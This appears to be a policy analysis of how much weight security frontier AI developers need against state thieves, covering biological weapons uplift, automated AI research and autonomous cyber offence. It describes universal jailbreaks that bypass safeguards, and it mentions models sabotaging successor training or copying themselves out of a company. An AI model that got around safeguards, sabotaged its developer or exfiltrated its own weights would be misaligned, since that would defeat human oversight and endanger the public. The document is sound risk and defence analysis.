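
### What the law requires

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, both affect what developers must publish about security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released in May, sets out how the company believes it meets both. OpenAI says its framework for California describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and its framework for the EU also covers adequate cybersecurity for its models.

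The legal document counts a risk as severe if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the *Preparedness Framework*'s, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but that does not necessarily mean the legal document's security requirements are stricter.

OpenAI sorts cyber offence, weapons and loss of control into three tiers of capability. The second and third tiers for cyber and weapons largely repeat its High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI describes one set of security measures for all its frontier models, whatever their tier, including encryption, approval by several people for access to weights, limits on the rate of access, staff screening and outside testing. It specifically mentions insiders but not state attackers, and gives no RAND security level.

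If OpenAI has interpreted its obligations correctly, neither California nor the EU requires a company to plan for a particular class of state attacker, or to reach SL4 once a model has a particular capability. Regulators could take a stricter view of what counts as adequate. OpenAI's document does not list New York's RAISE Act among the laws it is designed to meet, so it doesn't show which attackers that law requires developers to consider.

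The SL4 recommendations have no legal force of their own. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and covers SB 53 compliance in a separate document. The company would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that national regulation could eventually give these bodies that power, and that auditors or standards organisations could take on the role voluntarily until then.

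## Does help with biological or chemical weapons call for defence against states?

The answer depends on whom the model helps. It might help a novice make a weapon that specialists already know how to make, help a well-funded team of scientists create a new one, or speed up a state's own weapons programme. Novices are unlikely to be able to steal a well-protected model themselves, so a model that helps only them needs protection against states mainly if copies stolen by states tend to leak. The case for protection is stronger if the model can replace a rare specialist, because one capable team with a private copy might be able to cause a catastrophe.

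Developers' thresholds roughly follow these groups. Google's threshold is about people with low to medium resources. Anthropic's lower threshold is about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and its higher one is about well-resourced teams.

Google measures a model's help against a baseline with no generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes only the best models of 2023. A model can therefore cross either threshold even if an open-weight model already gives the same help. Crossing a threshold shows that the capability is dangerous, but stealing the model could still add little harm.

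The thresholds also combine chemical and biological weapons, which pose different risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of all the company's models, gives priority to biological weapons that could start a pandemic. Anthropic thinks a chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Most of the case for very expensive protection therefore concerns biological weapons.

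### Novices, theft and jailbreaks

Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but Google stops at SL2+ because it expects the people helped most to be bad at stealing models. That is probably true of most novices, but "medium resources" covers a wide range. A well-resourced terrorist group, which RAND places in OC3, could hire hackers or bribe an employee. This risk is a reason to consider SL3, but it does not by itself justify SL4.

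Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in May 2025, when it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop insiders working for a state. It thought the danger came from large numbers of people having access to a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get this access through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording almost any request so that a model ignores its safeguards.

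Most attempts to build a biological or chemical weapon would fail, so the total risk depends heavily on how many novices try. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the work as requiring considerable knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often held up by one or more especially difficult steps. Someone who posts a universal jailbreak online lets every user of the hosted model get around its safeguards, while a thief who keeps the stolen weights private gives nobody else access.

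However, a jailbreak has to keep working for as long as the person needs help. In the February report, Anthropic says it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. When it activated ASL-3, it aimed to strengthen its filters against newly discovered jailbreaks within days to weeks. If a novice needs twelve weeks of help and the company blocks a jailbreak after two, none of a thousand novices using it would get all the help they need unless they kept finding new ones. Twenty people with a leaked copy of the weights could keep using the model for as long as they like.

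Anthropic recognised this advantage in 2025, when it described stolen weights as a source of the "persistent and unfettered access" that attackers need in its threat model. As a developer gets better at blocking jailbreaks, theft accounts for more of the remaining risk. The jailbreak argument is therefore strongest when the hosted model's safeguards are weak, and it is not a permanent reason to neglect security.

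People can also get unfiltered answers without a jailbreak or a theft. As of February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters that block help with biological weapons, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for markets in leaked access keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

Mistakes can have the same effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. For most attackers, exploiting a stolen account or a contractor's unfiltered access is easier than stealing guarded weights, although a developer can close an account once it notices the problem.

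Most of the misuse that developers know about also happens on their own servers, because they can see it there. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This confirms that some people try to misuse the hosted product, but it doesn't show that theft is rare, because Anthropic would not see what anyone did with a stolen copy.

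### If a state passes the model on

Both companies' arguments weaken if a state steals the weights and they become public. Google's argument concerns what novices can steal, but novices wouldn't need to steal public weights. Anthropic's argument concerns how large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and a public leak is one way they could.

A state that steals a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons has a strong reason to keep it from them, because a pandemic started by a terrorist group could kill the state's own citizens. Deliberately handing it over would be reckless even for a government hostile to the developer's country. The model is more likely to get out through a careless contractor or a corrupt official, or because a second thief steals the state's copy.

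A pandemic would be so severe that even an unlikely leak could matter. In the invented example of the poison model, SL4 was worthwhile if the chance of a leak or sale was above about 3 percent. If every amateur with the weights did ten times as much harm, because the weapon could start a pandemic, SL4 would be worthwhile if the chance was above about 0.05 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a leak precisely enough to say whether it is above 0.05 percent.

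This makes the second-hand route hard to dismiss for biological weapons, but the same calculation is just as sensitive to how much the model helps an amateur. If the help makes little difference in a laboratory, the expected harm from a leak may be small even though a successful attack would be terrible.

### What trials with novices have found

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting real laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks represented the skills needed to produce a virus.

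Only 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the core sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

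Only about nine of the 153 participants completed the whole sequence, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. But the trial is still evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist.

Models seem to help much more with planning. Anthropic's February report describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

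| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | None |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times would call for ASL-3 protections. Opus 4's measured uplift was below that, but its score's margin of error included 70 percent, which is 2.8 times the control group's score. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

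Making a weapon takes more than a good plan, and the two trials together suggest that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in 2025. Experts disagree about how serious an obstacle it was. Anthropic lists among its main uncertainties the importance of "tacit knowledge", practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. It is also unsure how skilled real attackers would be, and how well safe substitute tasks predict success at dangerous ones.

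These results are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 48 percent on a test of practical virology questions on which human experts averaged 22 percent. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for that model, because it already applied ASL-3 protections to its strongest models and reserved the expensive trials for weaker ones whose status was less clear. This saves money when the choice is between ASL-2 and ASL-3, but it leaves little direct evidence on whether the strongest models need more than ASL-3.

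Anthropic's judgement has since become less reassuring. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary by hugobowne, reports that the company thought its Mythos Preview model had probably crossed the lower weapons threshold. According to a summary on the investor site Webull, by August 2026 Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed it. This is a precaution and does not show that novices can now succeed in a laboratory.

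The evidence on novices therefore supports strong safeguards on the hosted model and protection against non-state thieves. Misuse by novices would justify SL4 only if models now help them considerably more than the 2025 trials found and there is a real chance that a stolen copy would leak.

### Expert teams

A trained team would have fewer of the practical difficulties that stopped the novices, but it may lack one of the few people who know how to create a new weapon. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could provide that person's expertise, from designing the agent to using it.

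The jailbreak argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a capable team. One private copy of the model may be enough for such a team, whereas a thief would have to share the model widely to produce many attempts by novices. A private copy would also be more useful to the team than a jailbreak, since months of work on a hosted model would give the developer many opportunities to notice.

The team itself might be able to steal the weights. Anthropic imagines it having millions of dollars, which is more than the budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. But the team would need most of that money for its weapon, and it would lack the government backing of an OC4 attacker. A private team is therefore more likely to be a strong OC3 attacker than an OC4 one, and SL3 might be enough to stop it.

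The case for SL4 depends more on states that could use the model themselves or supply such a team. A team with money could buy the weights from a state or a corrupt official, which is more plausible than a state giving them to amateurs. A government that already supports an armed group might also share the model with a few trusted scientists. Anthropic doesn't spell out this route, but its recommendation depends on the strongest plausible attackers, which would include states.

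Google has no threshold for helping well-funded expert teams, and its argument about thieves with little money does not apply to them. The difference between SL2+ and SL4 therefore comes mostly from the users each company has considered. Google could accept Anthropic's reasoning about expert teams without changing its view of novices.

Whether any model has reached the higher threshold depends on the threshold's exact wording, which Anthropic revised in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires that a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

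The change in wording could matter a great deal in practice. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing novel weapons. In June, in the system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The two June findings are consistent under the new wording, because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing the specialist they lack. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had more difficulty explaining why such a model fell short.

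The revised threshold requires a model to contribute more expertise, but the resulting weapon doesn't have to be as destructive. The February report described novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas the current policy also covers weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's.

It makes sense to require that a model be able to replace an expert. Almost any useful scientific tool gives experts some help, so a threshold that counted all such help would apply to models that add little danger. But this requirement gives a late warning, because a team that has one mediocre specialist, or can consult a good one briefly, might succeed with a model that could not do the specialist's whole job. If SL4 takes years to build, a developer would have to start work on it while its models were still only assisting experts.

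Anthropic maintained in August that its models had not reached the higher threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees parts of the company's safety policy, could have requested an outside review before Anthropic published that assessment but had not done so, as thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outside review would be valuable here because the distinction between helping a specialist and replacing one is largely a matter of judgement.

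### State weapons programmes

A state programme is the simplest case in one respect, because the government that steals the model can also use it. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programmes covered models that could help a programme that already had relevant experts, by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing major technical barriers. Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4 security, which was intended to stop theft by states.

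In the same policy, Anthropic explained that ASL-3 did not require protection against states that specifically targeted the company, because further testing was supposed to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason no longer applies once a model substantially helps state weapons programmes. In February 2026, Anthropic still said its security made theft difficult for most attackers, but not for those backed by a nation-state.

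It is harder to say how much a model would add. A large state can train, pay and equip its own specialists, so a model would probably not give it an ability it could never have acquired otherwise. The model might still save time or allow a smaller team to do the work, which would also make the programme easier to hide. A smaller state with competent scientists but none of the few hundred people who can design a new weapon would gain much more.

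So the states that gain most from the model may not be the ones best able to steal it. This resembles Google's point about novices but is less reassuring, because many intelligence agencies can carry out OC4 operations, and a smaller state could buy a copy of the model or receive one from an ally. It would also have the facilities and trained staff to act on the model's advice, which most novices in the laboratory trial could not do well.

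However, many weapons programmes never lead to an attack. A government may want a weapon to deter others, and it would have good reason to fear a pandemic that it could not confine to its enemies. The harm from theft depends both on how much faster the state can build the weapon and on the chance that the weapon is used or escapes by accident. A state might be more tempted to use a targeted chemical weapon, but such a weapon would be less likely to cause a global catastrophe.

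The trials with novices can't resolve this, because how much a model helps beginners, compared with an internet search, is weak evidence of how much it would help people who have worked on weapons for decades. A more relevant test would give experienced specialists difficult but safe research problems, then measure how much time a model saves them and whether it solves problems they could not. Even a large effect would not show what a particular government intended to do with the result.

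On present evidence, a model that only helps a mature state programme work somewhat faster is a weak reason for SL4. The reason is much stronger if the model gives a smaller state expertise it lacks, which is very similar to Anthropic's case of the expert team.

Anthropic no longer has a separate threshold for state weapons programmes. Its threshold for automated research covers weapons development in principle, but the company tests only for AI research. A model could therefore greatly speed up a state's weapons work without those tests detecting it.

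## Does the automation of AI research call for defence against states?

Automating AI research calls for defence against states once a stolen model would let a rival state improve its own AI much faster. Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4, the highest level in either company's framework, for models that can fully automate the research. The people who gain most from a model that helps novices make weapons could never steal it. But AI research also takes expert staff, months of experiments and a great many chips, so a model that automates it is most useful to states with their own AI industries, which are also the attackers best able to steal it. Such a state could use the model immediately, while a terrorist group could do little with it except sell it.

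It is less certain how much the weights alone would speed up a thief's AI research, or whether developers can tell in time that a model has become good enough to need this protection.

### A better model or a faster pace

A stolen model usually gives the thief a better model than it had before. If the stolen model automates AI research, it can also help the thief improve its own models faster, and that advantage may keep growing long after the theft.

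Suppose a rival is one year behind the leading developer and both have progressed at the same pace so far. If each year of progress at that pace counts as one point, the leader's best model is at 10 and the rival's is at 9 on the day of the theft. Stealing an ordinary model puts the rival at 10 immediately. But the rival cannot learn from the weights how to build the next model, so its own research continues from 9. Its own models reach 10 a year later, and the stolen copy is then no better than they are. If the stolen model also doubles the speed of the rival's research, the rival's own models reach 10 after six months and keep improving at the faster pace.

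This table gives the level of the best model the rival has in each case.

| Time since the theft | No theft | Theft of an ordinary model | Theft that also doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 years | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 years | 12 | 12 | 15 |

Over the first year, the theft that doubles the rival's pace gives it a cumulative advantage only 1.5 times as large as the ordinary theft does. Over three years, the advantage is 9.5 times as large, because the benefit of the ordinary theft ends after the first year. An estimate of marginal harm that covers only one year will therefore miss most of what makes this kind of model worth protecting.

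The theft's effect on the leader depends on the leader's own pace. If the leader continues at its old pace, the rival catches up after a year and then overtakes it. If the leader also uses the model to double its pace, the rival is one year of progress behind after three years, instead of the four it would have been without the theft.

The table exaggerates the harm by assuming that the rival would never automate research by itself. Suppose the rival's own models also double its pace once they reach 10. Without the theft, the rival gets there after a year and speeds up, so after three years it is at 14 rather than 12. The theft now adds one year of progress instead of three. The rival still reaches every later stage six months sooner, which is more than an ordinary theft achieves, but its advantage from the theft no longer grows. The case for SL4 depends on how much harm a state could do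 with a six-month head start. If each new model speeds up research further, those six months will cover more and more progress.

Faster AI research also brings the other triggers closer. Anthropic tests AI research first partly because acceleration there could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. A state that steals a research model may not be able to use it to design a new pathogen or break into a power grid, but it could use it to build a model that can. Google DeepMind's post *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives a related reason for its high security levels in this area, which is that society might be unable to manage or adapt to the pace of change if the ability to automate AI development spread without control. That would be a problem even if the thief planned no particular attack.

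### Why Google recommends only SL3 for acceleration

Google accepts that unrestricted access to a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress could greatly help an attacker build more powerful models, with long-lasting consequences. But it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, rather than from the model alone. A thief with only the weights might lack the software that gives the model its tasks, the tests that check its results, and staff who have learned when to trust it. Google therefore concludes that stealing the weights would have less impact, which counts against security measures that would slow innovation considerably.

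A model that fully automates AI research can do the work of a whole research team, so someone who steals it depends much less on the developer's staff and methods. Google thinks that a thief with enough computing power might quickly reach capabilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. This could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman AI. Google therefore recommends "exceptional security" for such models, even if it substantially hinders innovation.

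The workflow argument is convincing for a thief that has never run an AI laboratory, but weaker for the states most likely to attempt the theft. They could give the model to their leading AI companies, which already have workflows built around weaker models and might adapt them fairly quickly. An attacker able to copy a terabyte of weights could probably also copy the surrounding software, which takes up far less space. The attacker would still lack some of the developer's know-how, which exists only in people's heads.

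Anthropic seems to agree that knowledge of how to use the model is valuable. In November 2026 it removed much of the evidence from an outside assessment of its research pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it might give others a roadmap for going faster. This supports Google's view that much of the benefit comes from things other than the weights, but it does not show that the weights are of little use without them.

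### What counts as a doubled pace

Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for a doubled pace of progress, meaning two years of AI progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year triples the computing power used for training and makes the algorithms three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls a ninefold effective scale-up. Because progress multiplies from year to year, a doubled pace means a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year, rather than 18 times.

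The ninefold figure is only an illustration. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that the real average from 2018 to early 2024 was about 35-fold a year, and it set the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. The current policy has no fixed number. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

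Doubling researchers' productivity would usually not be enough to double progress, because researchers share a limited supply of chips and have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic also excludes a doubling of progress caused mainly by hiring more people or buying more chips. This exclusion matters for security because a thief who steals the weights does not get the developer's staff or data centres.

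Anthropic required only ASL-3 security at its lower 2025 threshold, for automating entry-level research, because the dangers it had in mind generally did not involve theft. It worried that the model might sabotage the company's work, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. SL4 would be poorly suited to that danger, since the developer would already be running the harmful copy.

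Theft by states became the concern at Anthropic's higher 2025 threshold, which covered dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security at that threshold and expected that it might need something stronger. The current recommendation of roughly SL4 is less demanding. But a model that automates research could attract the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop, so SL4 looks more like a minimum than a safe level of protection for full automation.

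The distinction between sabotage and theft is less clear in practice. Google points out that securing the weights also helps stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Anthropic's recommendations for automated research also cover insiders, including the chief executive. An employee who secretly runs harmful research on the developer's machines does not need to steal the weights, and already has the chips and workflows that an outside thief would lack.

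### Why a steady pace does not count

Since July 2026, Anthropic's threshold has excluded cases where AI tools only keep the pace of AI progress steady. For example, the tools might double a pace that would otherwise have fallen by half. The slowdown elsewhere might continue to cancel out the gains from AI, so a steady pace is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the creation of still better AI.

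But the thief's gain depends on how fast it would have progressed without the stolen model. In this scenario, a rival without AI tools would slow to half the old pace and reach 10.5 after three years. A rival that stole the tools would continue at the old pace and reach 12. The theft would add 1.5 years of progress even though nobody had sped up, so a developer that used Anthropic's threshold to decide when to defend against states would miss this case.

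Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. A test for runaway progress would give an ambiguous result for that period, but the models may still have been well worth stealing.

### How close the models are

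In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), quotes the statement from a filing of 10 November for the company's planned sale of shares. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, that the model probably did not meet the threshold by itself and did not seem close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic has therefore met the part of its test that concerns pace, but only on the basis of a forecast.

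Anthropic's earlier measurements were close to the threshold. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

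The most detailed evidence comes from the eleven weeks that METR's staff spent at Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

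METR relied mainly on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

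The estimate has risen as newer models have entered the data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, traces it from at least 1.5 in the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's assessment, which included unreleased models. Including the unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then returned to its old pace. The commentary also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had already been crossed.

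METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI, so AI would have made its research about 60 percent faster. If a stolen model did the same for the rival in the example, the rival would be at 13.8 after three years instead of 12, still assuming that it could not automate research by itself.

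People also still do much of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's assistance and that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main source of progress, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

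Employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Still, a twelvefold gain in productivity alongside a doubled pace would fit Anthropic's warning that more research work does not produce proportionally more progress.

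The measured doubling could be wrong in either direction. Infobae reports that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on the messier work of real research. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more kinds of research. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

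Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. The assessment also says that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

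The available evidence supports a large speed-up at one company, with people still directing most of the work. That matches Google's description of acceleration, for which Google would recommend SL3, and meets Anthropic's test for SL4. This evidence does not suggest that any developer has reached full automation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, full automation could be close before SL5 is available, since the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

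### Whether a thief would have enough chips

A state that steals a research model still needs chips to run many copies of it, test the ideas it produces and train the next model. Google makes the same assumption when it limits its warning about full automation to attackers with adequate computing power. A shortage of chips would reduce what the state gains from the theft, and Anthropic's ninefold example gives a rough idea of how much.

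In that example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a total scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Suppose the rival's computing power keeps growing at the usual rate and the stolen model doubles only the pace of its algorithmic progress. Its algorithms then improve ninefold in a year, and the total scale-up is 3 × 9 = 27. At the normal pace, a 27-fold scale-up would take a year and a half (ninefold in the first year and threefold in the next six months), so the rival's overall pace rises by half rather than doubling.

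If the rival cannot get any more chips, then without the stolen model it has only the threefold improvement in algorithms, which is half the normal pace. Stealing the model raises that improvement to ninefold, which is enough to keep up the normal pace with no growth in computing power. Losing this model could therefore be especially damaging for a country trying to hold back a rival by restricting its chip supply.

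These figures probably overstate what the thief would gain. They are based on the assumption that algorithmic progress can double without extra chips, but many improvements come from experiments that need them. A state with very few chips might gain almost nothing, while one with large data centres could gain a great deal. The objection is therefore strongest for small states and non-state groups. It is much weaker for a major power with its own AI industry, which is also the attacker most likely to be able to defeat SL3.

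### Whether the trigger comes too late

Researchers can measure an acceleration in AI research only months after the model that caused it was built, and by then someone could already have stolen that model. They first have to build better models, test them, and collect enough results to distinguish a new trend from a lucky jump.

In its first share filing, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Zinner reports, the company added that this had already happened. METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed by 15 July, almost four months before Anthropic's announcement on 10 November. During that time Anthropic finished training several unreleased models, which accounted for much of the acceleration METR measured.

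Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. An honest forecast can give earlier warning, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. The November filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the material METR could not publish. A company under commercial pressure could put off expensive security by forecasting slower progress, and outsiders would lack the evidence to object.

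Even a good forecast may not leave enough time to reach SL4. A developer would do better to start building the protection when models can perform particular research tasks, and use the pace of progress to confirm that it has become urgent. Anthropic's 2025 policy had an early marker of this kind. The company aimed to have met or nearly met its ASL-3 security standard by the time its models could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The current policy suggests that it might be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions.

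The pace test also leaves open which weights need protection. It measures the progress of a whole company, so Anthropic could say that it had met the threshold while its newest released model had not, but a thief steals a particular model. Until developers can tell how much each model contributes to the speed-up, the cautious course is to give the same protection to every model their researchers rely on, including unreleased ones.

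## Does autonomous cyber offence call for defence against states?

A model that can break into well-defended systems without human help would be useful to almost any state, and a stolen copy could start doing damage within days. Google still recommends only SL2+ for such models because it expects defenders to adapt. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this expectation. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but many computers get the repairs slowly, and a state that stole a model early could attack before the repairs began. Cyber models also help weak attackers steal other models, including models that only criminals or terrorists would misuse.

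### What a thief could do with the model

States already employ people to hack foreign networks, so they would predictably use a stolen model that can hack. Governments spy on foreign computers all the time, in peace as well as war, whereas they may never dare to use a biological weapon.

Besides the weights, the thief would also need only enough computers to run the model, not a laboratory or months of experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens in its tests on simulated networks. At the price RAND cited in 2024, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost under $500. A newer model might cost several times more, but any state could afford to run many copies at once against different targets.

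Theft matters more when the developer tightly restricts the hosted model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of the test tasks that required it to demonstrate a working attack on a known type of flaw or target, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent. A state that uses public AI services for hacking has to get past these restrictions, but one that stole the model could remove them.

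A thief could also use a stolen cyber model to steal other models. In the earlier invented example, a state had a 20 percent chance of stealing the weapons-lab model when it was protected at SL4, which meant 100 units of expected harm. If a stolen cyber model raised that chance to 30 percent, the expected harm would rise to 150 units. The extra 50 units count as part of the harm from losing the cyber model, even if a different company owns the weapons-lab model.

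### What the tests have found

In one test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a complete attack on a simulated corporate network takes 32 steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that an early version of the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed an attack on a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that attack.

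Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. The 95 percent interval is about 26 to 88 percent for 6 successes in 10 and about 7 to 65 percent for 3 in 10, so the newer version may not be twice as good. Even the lower rate of 30 percent could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 66 percent of the time.

Real attacks would usually be harder, because the simulated networks were small and undefended and the models began with access to them. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the next two attempts. The institute plans to add active defences to its tests.

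It also estimates how quickly models are improving by tracking the longest tasks they can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. These are separate tasks that range up to 12 hours. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but the institute does not know whether they are the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

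These estimates are based on few models and few long tasks. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solve nearly all of them, so the tests no longer show the limit of what the best models can do. The institute also allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time, but a state could allow far more.

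If a developer takes two years to build SL4 security, models will by then be able to complete tasks eight times longer at the November doubling rate, or about 34 times longer at the February rate. A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous capability before starting could therefore end up protecting a much more dangerous model than the one that prompted the work.

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, the first time it had given any model that rating. Part of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to guide its research. Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test,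 Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges.

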